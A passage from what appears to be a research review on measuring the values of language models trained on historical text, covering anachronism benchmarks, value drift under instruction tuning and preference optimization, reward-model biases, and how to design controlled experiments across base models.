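| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

If the fine-tuned model's text had been indistinguishable from the real books, experts would have picked each about equally often. The test doesn't show what caused the difference. An expert may have noticed a modern phrase, a fact that nobody knew in 1914, or an attitude that seemed too mild.

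*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* tentatively concludes that simulating historical perspectives reliably may require pretraining on period text. This kind of fine-tuning fell short in the expert test, but the test did not include GPT-1914, so it provides no evidence that period pretraining would have done better on facts or attitudes. The two fine-tuning results also come from different models. The model with a divergence of 0.002 had about ten times as many training examples as the models the experts judged.

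### Newer models on a harder test

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models newer than GPT-4o with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context. For example, a model has to explain how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was for Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian would have in 1922. The historian's real answer credits Indians themselves. One of the wrong answers, taken from a British colonial report of 1882, credits Macaulay.

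In the main test, the models wrote their own answers. AI judges scored the content, and a separate model estimated the date of the prose. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing in a given context | Knowledge and inference | Match to the requested date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
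| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

With the newest models, prompting matches period style much more closely than earlier results suggested. GPT-4o's answers looked 79 years too modern on average, while GPT-6 Astra's were off by four years. Answers from talkie, which was trained on old text, looked about 13 years too modern. Training on old text doesn't by itself teach a model to tell 1850 from 1920, and talkie's corpus probably contains more text from the later decades.

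Talkie is far behind on knowledge. Its weak results may partly reflect trouble with the instructions, since it also did badly at filling in missing text, a task similar to its pretraining.

No column measures values, but the one for writing in a given context comes closest, because the answer has to fit a particular person's outlook. Authentic answers average 90 on the judges' scale, so even the best models fall clearly short. Talkie's lead over GPT-4o is smaller than the 11 points that the researchers consider significant. When they paired the questions with the wrong contexts, GPT-5.4's score on these tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3, which suggests that it does adapt its answers to the person described.

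When the newest models still err, they tend to exaggerate how much the past differed from the present. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women can become excessively pious. A value profile based on such answers would probably make 1880 look too traditional.

For models with accessible probabilities, Underwood and colleagues also offered several answers and checked whether the model gave the authentic one the highest probability. The table shows how often each model did, in percent.

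| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing in a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

Here talkie leads in every category. Its advantage over the twin must come from the training text, because the two models are otherwise alike. Fine-tuning brought Qwen close to talkie at filling in missing text, but it closed only about a third of the gap in writing and made Qwen's knowledge slightly worse. Style still influences these results, since a modern model may assign a long authentic answer a low probability just because its wording is old-fashioned.

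A value profile needs evidence of how common each opinion was. A modern model may write a convincing answer for a clergyman of 1880, but that doesn't show what share of clergymen would have given it. A model whose probabilities matched the writing of the period could at least estimate how common an opinion was in print. Underwood and colleagues caution that no model they tested is good enough for this yet.

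### What is known about their values

Direct evidence about the values of period-trained models is scarce. Kocur prompted the Polish models with the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia", in period spelling. The middle-sized model continued with the hostile stereotype, common at the time, of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest imitated a demographic report with invented and contradictory figures, giving the province 700,000 foreign Jews but only 82,000 Jews in total.

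The opening was likely to prompt such text, so Kocur also used 2,577 neutral openings, taken from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model mentioned such a group in 320 of its continuations (12.4%). Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. If those 32 were typical, about 1% of all the continuations would be prejudiced, but three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. Five AI judges scored a similar set but didn't settle the question, because the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest.

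Kocur regards the antisemitic output as evidence that the models learned what was in their sources. That seems right, since Polish print of the period contained a great deal of antisemitism. But the counts cover only the period models, so they don't show how much more prejudiced those models are than a modern Polish base model. The counts also can't show how common such views were among people who never published anything.

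In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared the moral judgements of talkie and GPT-5.5 on twelve topics from old opinion polls, including contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage and women in high political office. They turned each poll question into an unfinished sentence, which the model completed with a judgement and a reason. One sentence was about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for both. They sampled 25 answers per item from each model and generally used the model's most common position.

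The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve topics. For instance, talkie's answer was "unsuccessful" for interracial marriage and "justifiable" for the death penalty for murder. The answers were divided on the other two topics, euthanasia and the physical punishment of children.

This doesn't mean that the models disagree on five sixths of all moral questions. The researchers chose contested topics and took four of the items from a ranking of the questions on which public opinion had changed most. They also had to force GPT-5.5 to take sides, because it often commented on the question instead.

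The wording also needed care. When a sentence described a woman "ending a pregnancy", talkie interpreted this as childbirth, so the researchers had to add "deliberately".

They then compared talkie's positions with the oldest available polls. On the eight items based on Gallup questions, talkie's position matched the majority's on five, while coin flips would have matched four on average. The researchers note that the abortion poll asked about a specific case, and that without it the result is five out of seven. But all the polls are from 1936 or later, some from the 1960s, so a mismatch could mean that public opinion had changed since 1930. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether talkie's values match those of its time.

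It is also unclear which version of talkie produced the answers. The paper describes it as instruction-tuned in one place and as not instruction-tuned in another. This matters because talkie's developers used Claude, a modern model, to help teach it to converse, and Claude's values may have influenced the result.

The experiment's main purpose was to study people. Its 240 participants predicted and discussed the moral judgements of either talkie or GPT-5.5. Before and after, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people of a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used talkie, compared with 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. A conversation with talkie can therefore change how people see the past, whether or not its answers are representative.

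The participants knew which kind of model they had, and the two models differed in size and ability as well as in date. Yakura and colleagues suggest comparing talkie with its modern twin in a future study. The twin would also help measure the models' own values. If researchers gave the same twelve sentences to the base versions of talkie and its twin, neither Claude's influence nor the models' size could explain any differences.

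## What instruction tuning and preference optimization do to the profile

Claude helped train talkie, and how much that matters depends on how far the last stages of training can change a model. Nearly every chatbot goes through these stages, including those that developers have pretrained further on Arabic or Hindi.

### Tracking a model's stance

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked four base models through instruction tuning and preference optimization: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. It used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. These came from PRISM, a collection of prompts that people from 75 countries wrote to chatbots.

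The model wrote five free-text responses to each question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each response supported the topic, opposed it or took no side. For example, a response that argues against closing the borders counts as supporting immigration. Averaging the probabilities over all responses gives three numbers per topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

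*Drift magnitude* is the change in one of these numbers between two points in training:

M = v(after) − v(before)

If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, M is 0.15. *Drift time* is the share of training steps that pass before support comes close to its highest or lowest value. Neither measure uses a target profile, so they show whether a model's values moved but not whether they moved closer to those of Egypt or of 1913.

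### Instruction examples carry a stance

The researchers trained each base model separately on two popular datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and the chatbot GPT-3.5. Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. Developers use both to teach models to follow instructions in general, and neither is meant to teach values.

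On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smaller Llama's neutrality by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised its neutrality by 0.01 and its support by 0.15. Each version moved toward the most common stance among its training examples on similar topics, which was neutral in WildChat (72.3%) and supportive in Alpaca (67%).

A neutral response can be a balanced answer or a refusal. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals, which means much of what the model learned was GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse. After such training, a base model pretrained on Arabic newspapers might state fewer opinions of any kind, rather than more Western ones.

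Some of the early shift may also be an artifact of how the base models were measured. Base models haven't learned to answer questions, so GPT-4o had to judge whatever text they wrote after the word "Response:".

### What a preference pair teaches

Bhatia and colleagues compared three methods of preference optimization. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) is the older approach, which uses a *reward model* to predict the raters' choices. It also includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its state after instruction tuning. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the pairs themselves and reduces this loss:

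L = −log σ(β [log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

c is the chosen response and r is the rejected one. π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under the model before this stage. β is a scale factor, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training multiplies the chosen response's probability by 7.4 and divides the rejected one's by 7.4. Each logarithm then contributes 2, so the bracket becomes 4. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.51.

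*Simple preference optimization* (SimPO) leaves out the comparison with the earlier model. It trains the model to give the chosen response a higher average log probability per token than the rejected one, by a fixed margin.

Preference optimization strengthens whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, whether or not the difference involves values. If both responses in a pair support immigration but the chosen one is better organised, the model learns to organise its answers better.

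### Does ordinary preference data change little?

The researchers applied all three methods to about 61,000 pairs from each of two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They conclude that preference optimization causes "minimal to no value drift". The table shows how much support changed after training on UltraFeedback, apparently in the smaller Llama that had first been trained on WildChat.

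| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Some of these changes are "minimal", but SimPO's change of 0.27 on climate action is not. SimPO also raised support for immigration by 0.18, more than the 0.15 increase from Alpaca that the researchers present as evidence that instruction tuning sets a model's values. DPO barely changed support for immigration or climate action, but it raised opposition to both by 0.10.

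The model also became less neutral in all nine cases, by 0.05 to 0.24. If it had learned from WildChat first, preference optimization undid part of the neutrality it had just gained. Ordinary preference data therefore seems to move stances less than WildChat did, but enough that a researcher steering a model should remeasure its profile afterwards.

To explain why the changes weren't larger, Bhatia and colleagues compared the stances of the chosen and rejected responses. In most pairs the stances were nearly the same, which they call a low *value gap*. The responses differed more in length, tone and writing style.

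### Pairs that differ in values

To test this explanation, they created pairs with a wide value gap. Qwen2.5-72B wrote two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the dataset always used the supporting response as the chosen one, and the other always used the opposing response.

The table gives results for the smaller Llama after WildChat. In each cell, the first number is the change in support when the chosen responses were supportive, and the second is the change in opposition when they were opposed.

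| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.00 / +0.08 | +0.53 / +0.46 | +0.15 / +0.02 |
| Abortion | −0.01 / +0.01 | +0.84 / +0.90 | +0.43 / 0.00 |
| Climate action | +0.05 / +0.04 | +0.44 / +0.57 | +0.24 / +0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 / +0.14 | +0.30 / +0.81 | −0.01 / −0.01 |

Preference optimization with DPO can overturn a model's stance. Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect as partial when the chosen stance was rare after instruction tuning, citing immigration as the example. But on abortion, opposition rose by 0.90, so the model must have ended up opposing it almost every time.

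SimPO increased support on most topics, but when the chosen responses expressed opposition, it raised opposition by no more than 0.04 on any of the 11 topics. Training with such a method could fail to give a model positions it rarely expressed before, which are often the ones a developer wants when steering it toward another culture.

The researchers attribute these differences to the methods' formulas. PPO's penalty for moving away from the earlier model is a plausible cause of its small effects, and PPO moved stances further when they weakened the penalty. But they also used higher learning rates for DPO and instruction tuning, at 20 and 40 times the rate for PPO and SimPO, respectively. Their additional tests varied β and SimPO's margin but not the learning rate, so they don't show how much of DPO's larger effect came from its higher learning rate. These settings follow common practice,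 so the results are a reasonable guide to the methods' usual effects but a weaker guide to what each could do.

The results for models first trained on Alpaca are unclear. In the paper's appendix, PPO shifted the Alpaca-trained Llama by as much as 0.54, which contradicts the claim that PPO largely preserves a model's stances. But the appendix lists the same magnitudes for the Alpaca-trained Qwen3 4B, so at least one of the two tables is almost certainly wrong.

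### What reward models inherit

Developers usually make a reward model by retraining an ordinary language model to output a score instead of text. In theory the score reflects the raters' preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the score also reflects the original language model.

The researchers took ten leading reward models, all built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the prompts asked for the worst thing. They then looked up the scores of words from two lists that psychologists had compiled. One list is about *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals, and includes "success" and "skills". The other is about *communion*, relationships with other people, and includes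 "love" and "friends".

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. This matters because a model that merely gave certain words high scores would have done so for both kinds of prompt. Both groups favoured communion among the ten highest-scoring replies, but the Llama-based models did so less strongly. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five and none.

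The same test gave less convincing results for moral foundations. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between the two groups was in the same direction whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. The difference may therefore have more to do with the words than with values.

Christian and colleagues found the difference between agency and communion in small Llama and Gemma models both before and after instruction tuning, so it already existed at the end of pretraining. They then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions on identical preference data. The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With roughly 100,000 preference pairs, it largely disappeared. In a smaller test with Qwen, though, that many pairs did not close the gap between Qwen and the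 other two.

These results concern only one-word replies. A higher score for "freedom" than for "love" doesn't imply a position on immigration or obedience, and the study didn't train chatbots with these reward models to see how the chatbots would respond.

### Secular leanings in reward models

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used longer responses and the dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map. GPT-4o answered 24 user questions from two opposite positions, such as for and against immigration, and rewrote the answers in 16 styles. The researchers combined 18 sets of values from real WVS respondents with 16 sets of style preferences to create 288 imaginary users. In each of the resulting 165,888 comparisons, a model had to pick the response that the user would prefer.

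One study tested two trained reward models and four chatbots prompted to act as judges, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without any information about the user, all six leaned toward secular responses. They also favoured responses that gave God little importance, expressed little national pride and did not support more respect for authority. Their preferences differed on abortion, homosexuality and trust.

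On the other axis, survival versus self-expression, the models' leaning was weaker and mixed. They favoured quality of life over security, which is a self-expression value, but they also moderately favoured responses with low life satisfaction and little political activity, which are survival values. Part of the pattern could come from GPT-4o, which wrote all the responses and may have written the secular ones better.

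Telling the models about the user helped only partly. With a full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, the best model picked the right response at most 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%, although the researchers had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when given just those statements. So the models could apply a value when it was pointed out to them, but often missed it among 200 others.

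When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. This may help explain why the value gap is low in ordinary preference data. UltraFeedback's ratings came from an AI model, and if that model also gave more weight to style, many of its choices would contain little information about values.

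### What base models already distinguish

Evidence from inside the models also points to pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The study built a vector for each of the five moral foundations in the same way as a steering vector, using about 200 short scenarios per foundation. It then tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation, such as loyalty, scored higher along that foundation's vector than other posts.

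The vectors separated posts about each foundation from unrelated posts in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, though often only modestly. Separation counted if the AUC was above 0.55, which means that a randomly chosen post about loyalty, for example, scores higher than an unrelated one more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Later training changed this structure differently in each family of models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the separation for care increased by 0.35, on a scale where base models ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. In Qwen2.5 7B, separation decreased for all five foundations, and in Llama 3.1 70B it changed little. Steering with the vectors was much more effective in the instruction-tuned Llama 8B and Mistral than in their base versions, but two to four times less effective in the instruction-tuned Qwen models. A vector that works on a base model may therefore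 need a different strength, or fail, after this training.

### Losing a value taught earlier

*Helpfulness Hurts* tested whether instruction tuning can erase a value that developers had deliberately taught. The study started with a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. One copy was then fine-tuned on 5,000 examples from Dolly, which contains general requests such as brainstorming and summarising, and another on 5,000 examples from Magicoder, which contains programming tasks.

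The test used questions such as how a farmer should deal with several hundred wild horses on his land. A judge model scored whether the answers took animals' interests into account. On the 30 English questions, the results were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 60.2% |
| After Dolly | 35.7% |
| After Magicoder | 65.2% |

The increase after Magicoder was small enough to be due to chance, but the drop after Dolly was not. The same ranking appeared on questions in other languages, although all the instruction examples were in English. The Dolly model recommended culling and fences for the horses and estimated the cost per animal. The Magicoder model also called culling effective, but said that humane killing is difficult and suggested fertility control.

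The researchers conclude that training for helpfulness damages such values because it uses the same parts of the model, while training on programming mostly uses other parts. They didn't measure this inside the model. More simply, the Dolly model may have become worse at answering in general, since its score on the benchmark's control questions fell from 56% to 22%. Its answer about the horses was also much shorter, which left less room for ethical considerations. Training an ordinary Llama on Dolly, without the compassion texts, would show how much of the drop was specific to the value taught earlier.

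The paper's broader claim is less reliable. On 67 English questions about general moral reasoning, the Magicoder model led by 25.5 points in one run and 2.8 in another.

Reinforcement learning lowered compassion further, to 15.4% with general requests and 30.3% with programming tasks. The two versions used different reward models, so the gap can't be attributed to the type of request alone.

### How these findings fit together

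Czolgowski and Iyasele emphasised the later stages of training as the source of a model's values, while Sukiennik and colleagues emphasised pretraining. The new evidence seems to support both views because the studies compare different things.

| Study | What varied | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | Training examples, with the same base model | Stance in written responses |
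| Christian and colleagues | Base model, with the same preference data | Reward for one-word replies |
| Ghate and colleagues | Reward model or judge, with the same responses | Choice between two responses |
| *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* | Model before and after later training | Separation of moral concepts in the activations |
| *Helpfulness Hurts* | Type of training example, with the same starting model | Consideration for animals in written responses |

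Suppose two base models support immigration in 30% and 50% of their responses, and training on the same supportive examples raises those rates to 70% and 80%. Instruction tuning has changed each model's values a great deal, but a difference from pretraining remains. Researchers will report the change if they compare each model with its base version, and the remaining difference if they compare the two tuned models. Neither result shows which stage matters more in general, since that depends on how much the base models differ and how much the examples differ.

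The internal evidence is compatible with either result, because a model can distinguish moral concepts without favouring any of them. DPO could shift a Llama model's answers against abortion without removing anything the model had learned about the subject.

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, reinforcement learning came directly after the compassion training, with no instruction tuning in between, so the model was still learning how to answer requests. Bhatia and colleagues also saw the largest shifts at that stage. This may explain why reinforcement learning had a larger effect in *Helpfulness Hurts* than the small changes they found would suggest.

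The order of training therefore matters. General instruction tuning can weaken values learned in continued pretraining, even when its examples have nothing to do with the target culture. Adding responses that express the target's values to the instruction data would probably protect those values better. Fine-tuning aimed at a country usually comes after all these stages, so it avoids the problem unless a developer later trains the model again.

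### Teaching a historical model to converse

No past era left a large collection of requests to an assistant with helpful replies, so developers of historical models can't instruction-tune them on conversations from the period. If they use modern examples, the model may adopt modern stances within the first few hundred training steps. Three projects have tried to avoid this.

For ProgressGym, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 pick value-neutral, timeless examples from modern datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly. This removes open statements of opinion, but the Dolly result suggests that examples can change a model's values without mentioning them. A filter for opinions wouldn't necessarily remove Alpaca's tendency to be supportive or Dolly's brisk, practical tone. Stopping the training early, as Qiu and colleagues did for at least one model, limits the damage. The Magicoder result also suggests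 that arithmetic and grammar exercises might do less harm, because they are about as far from moral questions as programming is. Old schoolbooks contain plenty of them.

Levine and colleagues first used material from manuals of talkie's own period to teach it to respond, then trained it further with Claude judging its answers. Luo and colleagues, who built TypewriterLM, object that such feedback "inevitably" introduces later language and behaviour.

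How much preference optimization changes the profile depends on what the judge rewards. Suppose 80% of talkie's answers about divorce are disapproving and 20% are tolerant. If talkie writes answers in pairs, 32% of the pairs will contain one of each. If the judge always picks the tolerant answer from these mixed pairs, 36% of the chosen answers will be tolerant. If each round of training makes talkie match the chosen answers, the tolerant share rises to 36% after one round, 59% after two and 83% after three. If the judge picks the tolerant answer in only 60% of the mixed pairs, the share rises to 23% after the first round.

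Talkie could already give every answer in this example, and someone in 1930 might have given the same ones. The judge changes only how often talkie gives each one. A search for later words or events would therefore find nothing, even though the value profile had changed completely. The secular leanings that Ghate and colleagues found make such a shift plausible, but they tested other judges, and Claude may have been instructed to reward only clear and relevant answers.

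Luo and colleagues took the strictest approach. Each of their responses comes from a passage written before 1914 and may contain only words from that passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Numbers must also appear in the passage. A program discards any response that breaks these rules, though it allows for changes in word endings and for scanning errors.

The researchers made two datasets this way. For the smaller one, a language model ranked candidate passages by quality, and the researchers kept the best 1,000 as responses. Claude Opus wrote a request for each one, and people checked the requests for knowledge from after the period. For the larger dataset, the researchers trained a copy of TypewriterLM to write the requests, so that they came from a period model. After another language model removed incoherent pairs, this dataset had 287,860 examples.

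The rule keeps out later vocabulary, but the same words can express opposite values. Suppose a passage reads "A child should obey, and should not question his father." The response "A child should not obey, and should question his father" uses the same words, so it would pass the check. Luo and colleagues want to stay close to the source, which makes such a reversal unlikely, but the program can't prevent it. A modern judge that ranks thousands of candidates by quality could also favour passages with more modern attitudes, as one could when rating talkie's answers.

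| Project | Source of the responses | Role of modern models |
|---|---|---|
| ProgressGym | Modern datasets | Select the examples |
| talkie | Period manuals, then talkie itself | Judge talkie's answers |
| TypewriterLM, 1,000 examples | Words from period passages | Write the requests and rank the examples |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | Words from period passages | Filter the examples for coherence |

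The larger TypewriterLM dataset is probably the least influenced by modern values, since a period model wrote the requests and the examples were filtered only for coherence. But period examples also reflect particular opinions. For a version of the smaller dataset, Luo and colleagues added 30 longer dialogues. Half use replies taken word for word from parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864. The others come from catechisms, which teach religious doctrine through questions and answers, and from authors such as Dickens and the ancient satirist Lucian. If a model adopts the stances of its instruction examples, as Llama did with WildChat, one trained on many such dialogues could end up with the opinions of clergymen and members of Parliament. Those opinions would be free of later influence, but they might not be typical of 1913, when few people held either position.

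Because the base version of TypewriterLM is available, researchers could compare the three approaches by training one copy with filtered modern examples, one with a modern judge and one with responses from period passages. They could then have all three copies and the base model complete the same unfinished sentences about divorce or obedience, as Yakura and colleagues did with talkie. The copy whose completions were closest to the base model's would have kept the most of what TypewriterLM learned from its books.

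## What a study of one model can show

If researchers ran that experiment, they might find that the copy of TypewriterLM trained with a modern judge approved of divorce far more often than the base model did. This result could establish that the copy's expressed values had changed. It would be weak evidence that modern judges change the values of other historical models, and almost no evidence that people in 1913 disapproved of divorce as the base model did.

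| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This model changed | The same model before and after, with several wordings and new questions |
| This method changes models | Several base models from different developers, each with a control |
| People of that culture or period held these values | Evidence about the people, from sources the model didn't learn from |

### Did this model change?

A developer who wants to release one chatbot only needs to know about that chatbot. They can compare its answers before and after training, but the change has to be larger than the effects of question format that Khan and colleagues measured.

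A claim about a model also has to specify which version was tested. In the probability test by Underwood and colleagues, the base version of talkie was right on 44.0% of the questions about knowledge and inference, and the conversational version was right on 25.1%. The two were nearly equal at filling in missing text. A finding about one version's values may likewise not hold for the other.

*Helpfulness Hurts* has strong evidence about particular models. It compares a copy of a base model trained on programming tasks with another copy trained on general requests. If there were no real difference between them, a gap as large as the one on the animal questions would arise about twice in a million tries. That calculation treats the questions as the sample, so it covers only how the result might vary with other questions of the same kind. There was only one copy per dataset, and both came from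 the same base model, so more answers from them couldn't show how another model would respond. The paper lists this as a limitation, yet it also proposes as a general principle that "any value that is absent from helpfulness training data is at risk". This principle may be true, but it is still a hypothesis.

### Why more runs can't replace more models

A claim about a method covers base models that nobody has tested yet. Base models may respond differently to the same training. A single base model also responds slightly differently each time, partly because the examples come in a different random order. With B base models and R training runs on each, the variance of the average effect is

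variance = σ_b²/B + σ_r²/(B × R)

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the effect between base models, and σ_r is the standard deviation between runs on the same model. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which indicates how far the study's average is likely to be from the average for models in general.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the effect is a change in the share of answers that favour obedience, with σ_b = 0.08 and σ_r = 0.03.

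| Base models | Runs on each | Total runs | Standard error for models in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.080 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.035 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 0.033 |

A researcher who trains one model five times measures only the variation between runs, and calculates an error of 0.03/√5, or 0.013. That is correct for a claim about that model, but for a claim about models in general the error is six times as large, and even 100 runs of the same model leave it at 0.08. Training six models once each takes only one more run than the five-run study and reduces the error to 0.035.

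The researcher can't discover the problem from the data, because they can't estimate σ_b from a single model. If the effects in different base models followed a bell curve around a measured effect of 0.10, about one model in ten would move the other way, even though 0.10 looks very secure at more than seven times the apparent error.

More questions make the measurement of each model more precise, but neither more questions nor more human participants add a base model. With 240 randomly assigned participants, the experiment by Yakura and colleagues is good evidence that talkie and GPT-5.5 affected people differently. It is weaker evidence that the age of the training text caused the difference, because each condition had only one model. The researchers acknowledge that no available model differs from a historical one only in its training cutoff. Even talkie's modern twin was trained on different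 kinds of writing.

Related models also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If the effects within a model family have a correlation of 0.5, the first term of the formula becomes σ_b² × (0.5 + 0.5/B), and the error for six models from that family is 0.062 instead of 0.035. All of ProgressGym's models started from Llama 3, and the four in *Value Drifts* came from two families.

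### How much do models differ?

Published results suggest that base models can differ greatly. The same Sri Lankan training data improved a small Qwen model but made Aya-Expanse worse, and steering vectors brought Qwen much closer to its target countries than they brought Llama.

Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama model to variations of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how much their rankings of possible replies differed.

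Christian and colleagues compared instruction-tuned Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). In all 21 pairs, the Llama model leaned more toward "Freedom" and the Gemma model more toward "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size. An experiment on small models may therefore underestimate a difference between large ones. However, the 21 pairs are evidence about only two model families, since the same few models appear in them repeatedly.

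There is much less evidence about random seeds, which determine the chance elements of a training run. Christian and colleagues fixed their seeds so that others could reproduce their results, and *Helpfulness Hurts* used a single seed to select its training examples. Neither study can show how much retraining with another seed would change the result. Someone planning a larger study would first have to measure σ_r by training at least one model several times.

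### Separating old ideas from extra training

Continued pretraining on old books can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the books' content. For example, any further training may weaken behaviors the model learned during instruction tuning. Researchers can measure this effect by training a second copy of the model on the same amount of modern text.

The numbers below are again invented. They show the share of answers that favour strict obedience.

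| | Before | After historical text | After modern text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Model B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A *difference-in-differences* calculation subtracts the change after modern text from the change after historical text:

Model A: (0.48 − 0.30) − (0.41 − 0.30) = 0.18 − 0.11 = 0.07

Model B: (0.60 − 0.52) − (0.50 − 0.52) = 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10

The historical content moved model B slightly more than model A. Most of model A's change came from training itself, so without the control it would seem more than twice as responsive to historical text as model B. Both copies of each model start with the same values, so those values cancel out when the copies are compared. The untouched model is still worth testing to measure the effect of training itself.

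The subtraction adds noise because each copy has its own random variation. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.03, the difference has a standard error of 0.042 with one run per text, so model A's 0.07 could easily be due to chance. Five runs per text reduce the standard error to 0.019.

The modern text must also resemble the historical text in everything except its date. If the old text is sermons and the modern text is web forums, the calculation measures the difference between sermons and forums. Even with a careful match, old prose is harder for a modern model to predict, so it may change the weights more. Training another copy on old text with little moral content, such as arithmetic books and railway guides, would help. If that copy moved toward obedience as far as the copy trained on sermons, the model was probably responding to signs of the period, as the model trained on old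 bird names did.

Other controls address different explanations.

| Control | What could otherwise explain the result |
|---|---|
| Several prompts | One wording favours the new answers |
| Several judges | One judge likes the new style |
| Questions unlike the training examples | The model memorised answers |
| A test of general ability | A weaker model's mistakes look like values |

*Helpfulness Hurts* shows why the ability test matters. The two copies differed by 56 percentage points on the benchmark's control questions and by about 30 on the whole benchmark. There were probably very few control questions, but the gap is consistent with a general loss of ability as well as a loss of compassion. The paper also recommends training a copy on a third kind of text, such as mathematics, to show whether training on programming protects the value or training on general requests damages it.

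A single judge scored every answer in that study. Researchers can test a judge first by giving it pairs of answers whose quality they already know. Underwood and colleagues did this for *Chronologic*, and used pass-or-fail judging only for questions on which the AI judge generally succeeded, with average error rates below 5%. Deciding what an 1860s Quaker magazine could plausibly have said is harder, so for such questions they compared each answer with several others, some authentic and some wrong.

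### The case for historical models as research subjects

Even a perfectly controlled experiment on many models would test models, not people. But the social psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues argued in a 2024 opinion piece in *PNAS* that models could also provide evidence about people of the past. They call such systems Historical Large Language Models, according to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s*.

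Psychologists already use old texts to study the past, an approach that Atari and Henrich (2023) want to develop further. With the texts alone, researchers can only count or classify what people happened to write, but they can ask a model trained on those texts new questions. According to the summary in *LLMs4All* (2025), its answers could reveal past psychology more faithfully than word counts do.

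In an interview for Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, Varnum gives two reasons for optimism. Researchers used ChatGPT to simulate the participants in 70 large survey experiments, and the results correlated at about 0.9 with those from real people. Current models also resemble Western populations, whose writing dominates their training text, so he expects a model trained on a different corpus to resemble the people who wrote it. He would like to test whether psychological differences between men and women found around the world today also existed hundreds or thousands of years ago.

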